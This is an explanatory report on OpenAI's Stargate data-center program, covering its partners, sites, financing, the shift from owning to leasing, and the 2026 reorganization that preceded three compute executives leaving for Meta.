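# The move of three OpenAI Stargate leaders to Meta in April 2026

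## Stargate and the three executives who worked on it

In April 2026 Peter Hoeschele, Shamez Hemani and Anuj Saharan left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. All three had worked on Stargate, OpenAI's program to obtain very large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). The Information's *OpenAI Stargate Leaders Depart in Latest Shakeup to Data Center Strategy* (2026) broke the news on April 9. A day later Bloomberg reported that the three were joining Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, citing people who asked not to be identified because the move was not yet public. Bloomberg Law carried the story as *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). The move drew notice largely because Meta was hurrying to enlarge its computing capacity, while OpenAI had paused a Stargate project in Britain and given up an expansion at its main site in Texas. Outlook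 Business' *The Stargate Shift* placed this contrast near the top of its account. None of the three appears to have explained the decision in public.

### Compute, and how companies count it

AI companies use "compute" to mean the chips that train and run their models, along with the buildings and power those chips need. Training a model means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well. Serving it, also called inference, means running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. Both take the same expensive equipment, and OpenAI has long held that more compute produces better models. Hoeschele told Ghaffary, Ford and Chang for *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Bloomberg Businessweek, May 2025) that Stargate's real origin was a research paper from the start of the decade. The paper, by a group at OpenAI, described "scaling laws", under which more capable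 AI requires ever more data and computing resources. The group included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

The industry measures large data centers by power because power limits how many chips a site can run at once and stays comparable from year to year as chips change. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Goldman's *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025), a Fortune profile of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimates that a gigawatt is roughly what 750,000 American homes draw.

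Stargate's headline gigawatt figures are nearly all for capacity that companies had planned or promised. Committed capacity is computing capacity promised in a contract, and it may be years from running, while operational capacity is switched on and usable. In November 2025, Goldman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion, for the equivalent of 30 GW. At that point, two of the eight buildings at the first Stargate site were in service. A reader who takes the headline figures for operational capacity will overestimate what OpenAI had by a factor of ten or more.

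### The announcement of January 21, 2025

For years OpenAI did not need to find its own data centers. A contract made Microsoft, its main financial backer, its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI ran its models on computers in Microsoft's buildings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, decided that the company would eventually need other options. Ghaffary and colleagues report that Altman spent half a year pitching the idea to prospective backers before it took shape in mid-2024, over many video calls with Larry Ellison of Oracle, a database company with about 3% of the cloud market, and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Altman said the hardest part was deciding whether the project should be part of OpenAI, a separate company, or an order to one builder for everything.

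OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new, separate company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would start deploying the first $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, were to buy the initial shares. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with SoftBank's Masayoshi Son as chairman. The announcement also listed Oracle, OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip companies Arm and Nvidia as technology partners. OpenAI would be the only user of the data centers, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

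Altman, Ellison and Son presented the plan at the White House beside President Donald Trump on the second day of his new term. Fortune (2025) reported that the $500 billion announced there was a goal, and that the project would start with $100 billion. The government is not one of the four funders, and Ghaffary and colleagues describe the president's support as promotional.

Critics disputed from the first week how much of the money existed. Elon Musk, who owns the competing AI company xAI, called the project "fake", and Amodei called it "chaotic". A person familiar with the agreement told Ghaffary and colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion at first, and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each. The companies declined to comment on those figures. If the figures are right, the partners' own money came to $52 billion, about half of what they had said they would deploy immediately.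 They planned to borrow much of the rest. Son said the partners would finance each project separately, with a mix of equity and debt, and told critics, "We don't need $500 billion in one day." Four months after the announcement, the new company, Stargate LLC, still had no board or chief executive, and it later stalled.

The January announcement contains no figure in gigawatts, although later accounts often attribute one to it. That figure comes from a joint statement by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank of September 23, 2025, which refers to a "10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January" (SoftBank, 2025). Since then, 10 GW and $500 billion have usually been cited together.

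The same statement uses the name more broadly. It calls Stargate OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and includes some projects with CoreWeave, a cloud company that was not among the four funders. The name therefore has two meanings. The Stargate joint venture is the company that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced in January 2025. The Stargate program is OpenAI's later, looser name for all its large computing deals, whoever owns the buildings. A data center in Abu Dhabi, for example, was outside the joint venture, Stargate LLC, from the start, though OpenAI was to be one of its customers. The three executives worked for OpenAI, and most of what the press called their work on Stargate was part of the program.

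### The first site, in Abilene

The first Stargate site is in Abilene, a Texas city of 129,000 people about 180 miles west of Dallas. Work began there in June 2024 under the code name Project Ludicrous, seven months before the White House event, so the site is older than the Stargate joint venture. Oracle had been looking for partners for the site and was talking with Musk as a prospective customer before Altman came in, according to an unnamed person cited by Ghaffary and colleagues. Musk chose a site in Memphis instead.

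A data center developer secures land and power and builds the facility for a tenant. At Abilene, two firms share that job. Lancium, an energy company, only found the land and provides the electrical infrastructure (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). In December 2025, it had just secured $600 million for its first 1.2 GW. Crusoe, a startup, constructs the buildings. Its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, expected Crusoe's costs to reach about $12 billion, excluding the Nvidia chips that would go inside.

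Much of Crusoe's difficulty lay outside the data center itself. Abilene did not have enough construction workers, so the company flew them in from around the country. Upgrades to a local grid can take years, so Crusoe bought gas turbines and had a power plant built on the site to supplement the utilities' supply. A cooling system that recycles most of its liquid kept water use low but increased electricity use. The city and the county granted large tax breaks, and in return Crusoe promised 357 permanent jobs, slightly more than an average Walmart Supercenter provides.

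Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-center firm, helped arrange the financing, with loans from JPMorgan Chase and other lenders. Oracle rents the finished buildings and fills them with servers, which OpenAI uses. Robb says OpenAI also helps fill the buildings, while Ghaffary and colleagues attribute that work to Oracle alone.

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and network equipment. Under this arrangement, Crusoe and its financiers cover the capital expenditure on Abilene's buildings, Oracle covers most or all of the expenditure on servers, and OpenAI pays for capacity as a customer. Abilene is therefore not a first-party data center, meaning one that OpenAI itself owns. During 2025, OpenAI also wanted some first-party data centers.

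The whole site is planned to have eight buildings with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. Robb reported that the first two went live in October 2025 and that the other six were due by the middle of 2026. That timetable fits Crusoe's estimate in the spring that the job would take slightly more than two years. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Robb gives each of the first two buildings 200 MW and 980,000 square feet, but eight such buildings would total 1.6 GW and nearly 8 million square feet, compared with the stated 1.2 GW and 4 million. The floor areas agree if 980,000 square feet is the size of both buildings together. The stated power total implies an average of 150 MW per building. The land area is 900 acres in one account and 1,400 in the other, possibly because Lancium's holding is larger than the part Crusoe was building on.

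Crusoe's $12 billion for 1.2 GW works out to $10 billion per gigawatt for the buildings. The partners' restated Stargate commitment of $500 billion for 10 GW works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, and Goldman's total for all of OpenAI's commitments works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. If the larger sums cover everything, the site and its buildings account for around a fifth of the cost, and chips and other equipment account for most of the rest. None of the companies has published such a breakdown, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It suggests why an organization that buys compute puts as much effort into chip suppliers and lenders as into land.

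### What a compute team does

OpenAI's own staff had to estimate how much capacity the company would need several years ahead, find sites and partners, compare their offers, settle terms, and follow each project until the machines were running. The company did not construct the buildings at Abilene and, as far as the published accounts show, did not borrow any of the money for them.

Ten days after the January 2025 announcement, OpenAI publicly invited proposals from anyone with suitable land and power, and asked architecture and engineering firms to submit their qualifications for designing sites. By May it was considering several states, including Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Crusoe was assessing another site in Amarillo, Texas, that it hoped to add to the program.

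OpenAI's industrial compute group was responsible for this. *Compute Business Operations Lead* (2025), an OpenAI job advertisement from October 2025, is the best description of the group from the period when Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan worked there. It describes the team as responsible for "securing and scaling the core resources that power our research and products". The resources it lists are energy, real estate, colocation (rented space in another company's data center), cloud providers and chip suppliers. Staff were to work with colleagues in engineering, finance, legal affairs and operations to identify, negotiate and carry out partnerships.

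Two later advertisements, online in August 2026 after the three had left, give more detail, but OpenAI had reorganized by then, so they may not describe the earlier work exactly. OpenAI's *Technical Business Development Manager* repeats the description of the industrial compute team almost word for word and adds data-center equipment to the list. OpenAI's *Business Development Lead, Compute Strategy* describes a job that covers a deal from the first idea through evaluation, internal approval, negotiation and signature, and then involves tracking delivery, risks and costs against the contract. The counterparties include utilities, landowners, cloud companies, semiconductor makers and banks. This advertisement also lists infrastructure financing, which the one from October 2025 does not mention, as part of the team's mandate. Applicants needed at least eight years' experience in fields such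 as business development, private equity or infrastructure finance.

So the job is largely commercial. People who do it produce agreements, and they need to understand chips and electricity well enough to write contracts about them. A company that loses such people keeps its contracts and buildings, but it loses their relationships with suppliers and their knowledge of which terms proved workable, which are harder to measure.

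### Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan

Hoeschele has by far the longest public record of the three. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits him and one colleague, Evan Morikawa, under "Deployment compute", and also lists him among several dozen people who worked on the training data. He was therefore at OpenAI by March 2023, when the report appeared. He may have been there earlier, because in late 2025 he recalled debates from "three years ago" in which he kept asking Brockman's side how much compute the company was really going to need. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) credits him and five others under "Resource Allocation & Problem Solving". The document does not explain that heading, but it presumably covers decisions about which projects got the scarce machines. There is little information about his career before OpenAI. Deep News' *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following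 Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*, a March 2026 article that relies on unnamed sources, calls him a long-time OpenAI employee and a former manager at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm.

His titles changed often in 2025. In May, Ghaffary and colleagues called him vice president of infrastructure strategy and operations. In September he was leading the industrial compute team, which OpenAI had just made a formal unit. In November Goldman called him the head of the Stargate team, reporting to Brockman, and the December issue of Data Centre Magazine (2025) listed him as vice president of industrial compute. These look like successive names for much the same work, since nothing in the published record suggests that he moved to a different kind of job.

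Several people ran parts of Stargate, so calling Hoeschele "head of the Stargate team" can mislead. Goldman presents Brockman as the executive in charge of the build-out, and Hoeschele speaks in that article as a subordinate, crediting Brockman with bringing deals together and making partners want to announce them. According to Deep News, Hoeschele and Chris Malone, an engineer who had worked at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, ran separate data-center teams under Brockman until late November 2025. A third manager, Keith Heyde, oversaw the physical construction of Stargate sites. Hoeschele's titles and credits all suggest a focus on strategy, operations and partnerships, while others largely handled design and construction.

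He had rare experience. He told Goldman that "very few people in the world" had ever thought about building a gigawatt data center and what that requires. The state of the industry supports this claim, though he had an interest in making it. According to Ghaffary and colleagues, only Amazon, Google and Microsoft had built cloud infrastructure on the scale that Stargate aimed for, and none had done it as fast.

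Little is on record about Hemani's role. Bloomberg Law and The Information both say, in nearly the same words and citing unnamed sources, that he worked on compute strategy and business development. The later advertisement for a business development lead in compute strategy gives a fair idea of what such work involves, but not of which deals Hemani handled or how senior he was. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* credits a "Shamez Hermani" under "GTM, Pricing, Finance", where GTM stands for "go to market", the work of bringing a product to customers. This is most likely a misspelling of Hemani's name, since the first name is uncommon and the surname differs by one letter. If so, he was at OpenAI by August 2024 and came to data centers from the commercial side of its products.

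Even less is known about Saharan. Both news organizations describe him as another leader in OpenAI's compute organization, but his exact title, projects, start date and earlier career are not publicly known. The strongest published evidence of his importance is that The Information includes him, with the other two, among the senior executives who helped launch the original Stargate effort. Later accounts that treat the three as equals in rank go beyond the evidence, because only Hoeschele's seniority is supported by public titles and interviews under his own name. Evidence of the other two's seniority comes from the judgment of reporters and their sources.

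### The size of the task in 2025

In a September 2025 note to OpenAI's staff, Altman wrote that the company had started the year with about 230 MW of computing capacity and expected to end it with more than 2 GW. That would be an almost ninefold increase, from the power demand of about 170,000 American homes to that of 1.5 million.

Commitments grew faster, and in the same month OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites in the United States. SoftBank said that these sites, together with Abilene and the CoreWeave projects, brought Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. OpenAI's compute staff therefore had to contract for capacity that would arrive toward the end of the decade while also finding about 1.8 GW that would be running before the new year.

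Abilene could supply only a small part of the nearer target. Its two finished buildings had at most 400 MW of capacity, by the higher published figure, and every other Stargate site in the September announcement was new. Most of the growth that Altman expected in 2025 had to come from data centers that other companies already ran or were about to finish. One obvious source was Microsoft. In January, when OpenAI announced a company to build its own computing supply, it also said it would keep increasing its use of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

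## How OpenAI moved from owning data centers to leasing them, January 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to own some of its data centers. Early in 2026 it still owned none, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was presenting this as a deliberate choice. Most of what outsiders know about the months in between comes from a February 2026 report in The Information, based on unnamed people involved in the project. Several outlets summarized the report, and *A year after the White House press conference* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, is one of the more detailed summaries. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank all declined to comment, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The companies' own announcements confirm parts of the story, mainly the resulting deals, but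 not the quarrels or the lenders' reactions.

### The partners' disputes

Disagreements reportedly began within weeks of the White House event. Three people involved said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank could not agree on who would lead the joint venture, what each company would do, or how to structure their cooperation. The January split between financial and operational responsibility did not settle who would own a building that one partner financed and the other designed, and OpenAI and SoftBank later clashed over this in Texas.

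Wallstreetcn reports that executives discussed turning Stargate into an independent company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI, and that some OpenAI employees might have moved to it. They also discussed using Stargate to raise money for chips and buildings, but neither plan went ahead.

On July 21, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported conflicts between OpenAI and SoftBank. According to the summary of that report in Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025), the partners had not completed a single deal and had cut their near-term plans from an immediate $100 billion to one small data center, probably in Ohio.

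OpenAI announced a 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle the next day. SoftBank had no part in it, although it had registered the Stargate trademark. OpenAI's announcement, *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), already used the name in its wider sense.

By February 2026 the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centers, according to The Information's sources. Its reporter Anissa Gardizy wrote in a column that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, had long joked that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe". Although the joint venture had stalled, the Abilene site was running, and Oracle and SoftBank were both developing other sites for OpenAI under two-way agreements.

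### The attempt to own data centers

Both anonymous sources and a named manager have described OpenAI's wish to own data centers. Keith Heyde, who was in charge of construction, told Data Center Dynamics (DCD) that "Stargate and OpenAI both have a self-build interest in mind". The interview appeared in DCD's November article *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), which drew on several months of conversations.

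Heyde's reasons had to do with design. Heyde said the plans for Abilene had originally been for something else, and that the builders then adapted them to Nvidia's newer machines. In its own data center, OpenAI could design for training from the start. Heyde's example was reliability. Cloud companies often aim for "five nines", or 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. OpenAI was designing for "three nines", or 99.9%, which allows almost nine hours. Training tolerates downtime better than serving customers does, because a training run can usually pause and resume from a saved copy. Accepting more downtime gave OpenAI more freedom in choosing power equipment and sites.

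After the January 2025 announcement, OpenAI employees traveled the country looking for land, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* recounts from The Information's report. They wanted sites for campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW each and prioritized places where a lot of power would become available in 2026 and 2027. The largest campuses would have matched the power capacity of the entire Abilene site. At Crusoe's cost of roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, the buildings for one campus would have cost $8 billion to $12 billion, excluding chips. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13 billion, according to the single unnamed source for Reuters' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says* (2026).

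The summaries differ on whether OpenAI could borrow the money. The Decoder says that lenders would not back billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. Tom's Hardware says that OpenAI would have had to pay a significant premium, which implies that some loans were available. Wallstreetcn reports both versions. Both could be true if lenders refused the terms that OpenAI could afford, but the evidence does not establish that nobody would lend to OpenAI.

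### Why a tenant's credit matters

A developer that borrows to build a data center repays the loan from the rent, so the lender cares who has promised to pay that rent and for how long. A lease signed by a large company with a long record of paying its debts makes the loan safer, and the lender charges less interest.

The interest rates that lenders quoted to OpenAI are not public, so this example uses invented ones. A developer borrows $10 billion and, for simplicity, pays only the interest each year.

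- At 6%, the interest is $600 million a year.
- At 9%, it is $900 million a year.

The three points cost $300 million a year. Over 15 years, the length of Oracle's lease at Abilene, they add up to $4.5 billion, not far short of half the original loan. (A real loan would usually shrink as the borrower repaid it, so the true difference would be smaller.)

Suppose lenders would charge 9% interest if OpenAI were the tenant and 6% if Oracle were. Oracle signs the lease, the developer borrows at 6% and can accept a lower rent, and Oracle sells the computing capacity to OpenAI. Oracle will want a fee for acting as the intermediary, but OpenAI still saves money if that fee is less than $300 million a year. Wallstreetcn notes that OpenAI had already used this arrangement in other deals.

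The arrangement shifts the risk to Oracle, which still owes the rent if OpenAI cannot pay. The risk of nonpayment remained a concern in August 2026, when Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia would provide credit support for part of an OpenAI data center in Ohio.

Altman came close to acknowledging the difficulty publicly, though he was talking about chips, not buildings. At Abilene in September 2025, he said it was "harder for us to pay for that all up front", because the revenue from a chip arrives over the many months customers use it. Under a letter of intent with Nvidia, OpenAI hoped to pay for chips as it went along, much as customers pay for cloud services. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman considered this financing model the most important part of that day's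 news.

### The 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's Stargate team met Oracle executives, including Clay Magouyrk, who then led Oracle's cloud business and later became co-chief executive. According to Wallstreetcn, they settled on one large deal for 4.5 GW instead of negotiating site by site. People who attended said this let the two companies spread their risk over several campuses, since others might be on time if one ran late.

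Within about two months OpenAI paused its plans to build its own data centers, and some of the sites it had been considering went to Oracle. One was a Vantage Data Centers project in Wisconsin. A note that OpenAI added in October 2025 to its September joint statement with Oracle and SoftBank supports this detail. In the note, OpenAI said that the statement's unnamed Midwestern site was in Wisconsin and that Oracle would develop it with Vantage.

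OpenAI announced the Oracle agreement on July 22, 2025. Wallstreetcn puts it in July 2024, which must be a mistake, since that is half a year before the Stargate announcement. OpenAI said the agreement, together with Abilene, brought the capacity under development to more than 5 GW, enough for over two million chips. These were plans at various stages, and the companies had not yet named the new locations.

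The published prices do not match. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle $30 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, a news summary of the deal. In their September statement, the companies valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. The two figures may come from different stages of the negotiations or count different things.

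OpenAI and Oracle agreed to share part of the economic risk, according to two people cited by The Information. Both pay if delays or overruns raise the cost, and both benefit if a project comes in under budget. A customer that rents capacity at a fixed price leaves construction risk to the supplier, but OpenAI took on some of it, presumably because Oracle was unwilling to carry all of it on a project of this size. Chen also reports in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives* that the deal gave OpenAI a say in the design of the facilities.

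At the Oracle sites, OpenAI is neither the owner nor the main borrower. Keegan, in *OpenAI's Stargate has been a chaotic mess*, more or less describes Oracle as borrowing and OpenAI as renting, but the borrowing is more spread out than that. For the New Mexico site, DCD cites an earlier report of $3 billion from the investment firm Blue Owl and as much as $18 billion in loans led by four banks.

### The compromise in Milam County

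Staff at OpenAI still wanted the company to own a data center. After the Oracle announcement, they returned to a site in Milam County, Texas, between Austin and Waco. OpenAI had drawn up plans for the site early in 2025 but shelved them during the talks with Oracle. Construction stopped, and OpenAI lost its general contractor because of the delay, Wallstreetcn reports.

OpenAI wanted the Milam County site to be its first self-built data center, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. In September and October 2025, members of the Stargate team, whom Wallstreetcn does not name, made several trips to Japan to negotiate with Masayoshi Son. One session lasted hours.

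OpenAI and SoftBank were still arguing about who would own the Milam County project when they announced it in the September statement as one of the new Stargate sites. Together, it and a SoftBank site in Lordstown, Ohio, were supposed to reach 1.5 GW within 18 months.

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that started out developing renewable power, ended up owning the data center, while OpenAI got a long-term lease and control over the design. The companies broke ground in October 2025 and announced the terms on January 9, 2026. OpenAI leases 1.2 GW, SB Energy builds and operates the site, and OpenAI and SoftBank each invest $500 million in SB Energy, according to OpenAI (2026). Summaries of The Information's report put the campus at 1 GW, which may be a rounded figure for the same project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026) describes SB Energy's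 business as developing, owning and operating data centers, which is consistent with the unnamed sources' account of who would own this one.

Design control covers four areas, as Tom's Hardware lists them:

- Cluster architecture: how many chips work together as one unit, and how the network connects them. This largely determines what size of model a site can train.
- Cooling systems, which limit how densely the operator can pack the chips.
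- Rack configurations: what goes into each cabinet of equipment, and how much power and weight the floor must support.
- Power infrastructure: how electricity reaches the racks, and how much backup there is.

These were most of the things Heyde had wanted from a self-built site. OpenAI gave up the land and the buildings, which it could not finance cheaply, and kept the technical decisions. It has design authority only where a contract grants it, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in saying that OpenAI has this authority over every campus it occupies. Heyde's remark about Abilene suggests otherwise, and Wallstreetcn says that only some of the agreements give OpenAI special rights over design.

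In OpenAI's announcement, "first-party data center design" means that OpenAI designed the Milam County data center. The site is not a first-party data center, because SB Energy owns it and is OpenAI's landlord. OpenAI has an indirect interest in the site because its $500 million investment made it a shareholder in SB Energy.

Milam County also differs from the Oracle sites in that OpenAI signed the lease itself, so anyone lending to SB Energy has to consider whether OpenAI will pay. The new equity and $800 million from the investment firm Ares probably eased that concern. But part of the equity came from OpenAI, and SB Energy also agreed to become a large customer of OpenAI. If OpenAI got into difficulty, SB Energy could lose a tenant, an investor and a supplier at the same time. Bloomberg counts the deal among the interconnected arrangements that worry people who fear a fall in demand for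 AI.

### The 10 GW goal and the other suppliers

In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank said they were on a clear path to securing the full 10 GW by the end of the year. They missed that goal, and Chen puts the amount they secured at about 7.5 GW, slightly more than the "nearly 7 gigawatts" in their September statement.

Both numbers refer to committed capacity. The Decoder describes the goal as commitments, through SoftBank and Oracle, for 10 GW over the following three years, so the 2.5 GW shortfall was in commitments, not working machines. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, puts OpenAI's operational compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the 2 GW or more that Altman had told staff to expect. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that OpenAI began 2025 with about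 230 MW, though he and Friar may have counted different things. Growth in 2025 was about threefold from Friar's starting point, or about eightfold from Altman's.

To get enough compute, OpenAI signed with many other suppliers. DCD lists a $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services, a cloud contract with Google that includes Google's own AI chips, and $22.4 billion of planned spending with CoreWeave. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft over an undisclosed period. That same month, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business.

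The agreements with chip companies work differently:

- AMD is to supply chips drawing 6 GW, starting in the second half of 2026. In return for deploying them, OpenAI earns the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. If AMD's share price holds up, those shares help pay for the chips.
- Broadcom is to deploy 10 GW of chips that it is developing jointly with OpenAI, by 2029.
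- Nvidia signed a letter of intent for 10 GW and an investment of up to $100 billion, in stages. By February 2026 Nvidia was instead close to completing a $30 billion investment, according to Reuters, and Tom's Hardware says that this one did not depend on how many chips OpenAI installed.
- Cerebras, a startup whose very large chips answer users quickly, is to add 750 MW in stages through 2028, according to OpenAI (2026).

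These gigawatts can't simply be added to the 7.5, because the chips need buildings with power, and many will presumably go into the sites that Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud companies are preparing.

The timing only partly supports summaries of The Information's report that present the deals with Amazon, Google, AMD and Cerebras as a response to Stargate's delays. Axios noted that OpenAI was already turning to Google by July 2025, and neither AMD nor Cerebras could do much about a shortage in 2025. Only the cloud contracts could provide compute soon. Wallstreetcn says OpenAI's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services) was lower than expected in 2025 because the company had to buy expensive compute at the last minute.

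### What the spending figures count

On February 20, 2026, news that OpenAI planned to spend about $600 billion seemed to many readers like a retreat. Fortune (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, compared the figure with OpenAI's earlier statement that it had committed more than $1.4 trillion. A few days later, summaries of The Information's report contained a third set of numbers.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Where it comes from |
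|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1.4 trillion | Commitments under Stargate and the cloud contracts | "The coming years" | OpenAI, on the record (DCD, Fortune) |
| About $600 billion | Total planned spending on compute, as told to investors | Through 2030 | Unnamed sources (Reuters, Fortune) |
| $665 billion, up from $450 billion | OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending | Through 2030 | The Information, via Chen |

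The second and third rows seem to measure nearly the same thing. They differ by about a tenth, which rounding or a different starting date could explain. If so, OpenAI's expected spending through 2030 had recently risen by $215 billion, just as the headlines suggested a cut.

Chen links that increase to the missed capacity goal. Buying at short notice can explain a bad year, but probably not $215 billion over several years. Such a forecast also depends on how much demand the company expects.

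The $1.4 trillion is the total OpenAI has promised under contracts, with no 2030 cutoff. If OpenAI keeps every commitment and spends $600 billion by 2030, about $800 billion must fall later. Part of it may, but that is a very large remainder, and OpenAI may not expect to use all of these contracts in full. Friar writes that OpenAI structures its contracts with flexibility and commits capital in stages as demand appears. If so, "committed" means something less firm here than it would for an ordinary debt. The original $500 billion for Stargate is the total investment by all the partners, not just OpenAI.

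### OpenAI's own explanation

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave the company's account in a post on its website on January 18, 2026, a month before The Information's report. She wrote that OpenAI manages uncertain growth by "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning". Depending on the contract, a company that rents data centers can cut back or switch suppliers if too few customers turn up, while an owner still has the building and its debt.

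Three days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Jessica Lessin, the founder of The Information, asked whether OpenAI was building its own data centers. Friar replied that OpenAI was "on a journey" and that using cloud partners was "a way to stay lighter weight on the balance sheet", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026). Friar added that partners such as G42 in Abu Dhabi also brought local expertise. The next step, Friar said, was the SoftBank project, OpenAI's first "build-to-suit", a building that a landlord constructs to one tenant's specifications. Friar said OpenAI was not building its own data centers because it had "great partners", but then asked, "where will we be in three years?"

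Neither statement mentions a failed attempt to borrow, but the two accounts do not contradict each other. A company that would have to pay more than Oracle for the same loan has a good financial reason to let Oracle sign the lease, and its finance chief can truthfully call that discipline. Friar's version leaves out that OpenAI first looked for sites to own, paused, and then tried again in Milam County. OpenAI seems to have come to prefer partners at least partly because it found out what ownership would cost.

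Friar was also much more positive about Stargate than The Information's sources. In Davos, Friar said that the project had gone "better than we all dreamed a year ago" and that OpenAI was already well over halfway to getting the $500 billion "built up". That is reasonable as a statement about signed contracts, but it cannot refer to finished data centers. Half of $500 billion would be 5 GW at the partners' own ratio of $50 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI was using about 1.9 GW from all its suppliers together.

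Two OpenAI employees told The Information that the company still planned to build its own data centers eventually, but no longer in the near term. In the meantime, OpenAI needed people who could specify its hardware requirements for data centers that other companies were building. It had hired Sachin Katti from Intel in November 2025 to lead that work.

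## New leaders and halted projects at OpenAI, November 2025 to early April 2026

Sachin Katti left Intel for OpenAI after less than a year as Intel's chief technology and AI officer. Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025) broke the news on November 10, 2025, and Intel confirmed that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, would take over Katti's duties. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced on social media that Katti would be "designing and building our compute infrastructure" for both research and products, as CRN's *Intel AI Leader Sachin Katti Decamps To OpenAI* reported.

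Katti's background differed from that of Peter Hoeschele, the former Deloitte manager who had been running OpenAI's industrial compute team. Katti spent much of his career in academia and likes to say that he had no real job until he joined Intel, a little over four years before Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) appeared. He told Bloomberg that construction takes about three years, "but our needs are changing every three months". He also said that the people who pay for such projects fear a cycle of boom and bust and invest very conservatively, "and understandably so". The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters* repeats the remarks and interprets them as being about lenders.

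### Hoeschele's place under Katti

After Katti arrived, Hoeschele and several other executives who had reported to Brockman began reporting to Katti, who himself reported to Brockman, according to unnamed sources in GMT8 Press' *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026). The exact date of the change is not public, but it had happened by mid-March 2026.

Hoeschele's field also seems to have narrowed. The industrial compute team's job advertisement of October 2025 had covered energy and real estate as well as cloud and chip suppliers. By March, Hoeschele led a group called Ecosystems and Partnerships for Industrial Compute, or "Epic" inside the company, while The Deep Dive was calling Katti the head of industrial compute. (That may not be Katti's formal title, since the Associated Press called him head of compute infrastructure.)

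The change was a demotion in rank, but less clearly one in terms of the money involved. Deep News lists the contracts that Epic looked after, including the cloud agreements with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Those three alone come to almost $590 billion at the values announced in 2025. A company that has decided to rent depends more on its contracts than on its construction managers, so Hoeschele's group arguably mattered more after the change than before. How he saw the change is unknown.

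### The reorganization reported on March 16, 2026

The new structure became public through Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI Names New Infrastructure Leaders Following Stargate Strategy Shift*, a report in The Information that relied on two people familiar with the changes. OpenAI had divided its computing work into three groups, all under Katti. Deep News, which carried a fuller version of the report, describes them as follows:

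- **Design.** Chris Malone, the former Meta and Alphabet engineer, and Adrian Caulfield, a former engineering head at Microsoft, led this group together. It worked out how OpenAI's clusters of AI servers should be built to suit its models, including how large a cluster should be and where it should go.
- **Partnerships.** This was Hoeschele's group. Besides the cloud contracts, it handled the chip agreements with AMD and Cerebras.
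- **Facilities.** Nick Saddock (in Deep News' spelling), a former data center director at Alphabet, followed the progress and operation of the sites that other companies were building for OpenAI, including Oracle's. He dealt with construction firms and network teams so that servers would come online as soon as possible.

OpenAI's own chip project stayed outside this structure. Richard Ho, who ran it with Broadcom, reported to Brockman, as Katti did.

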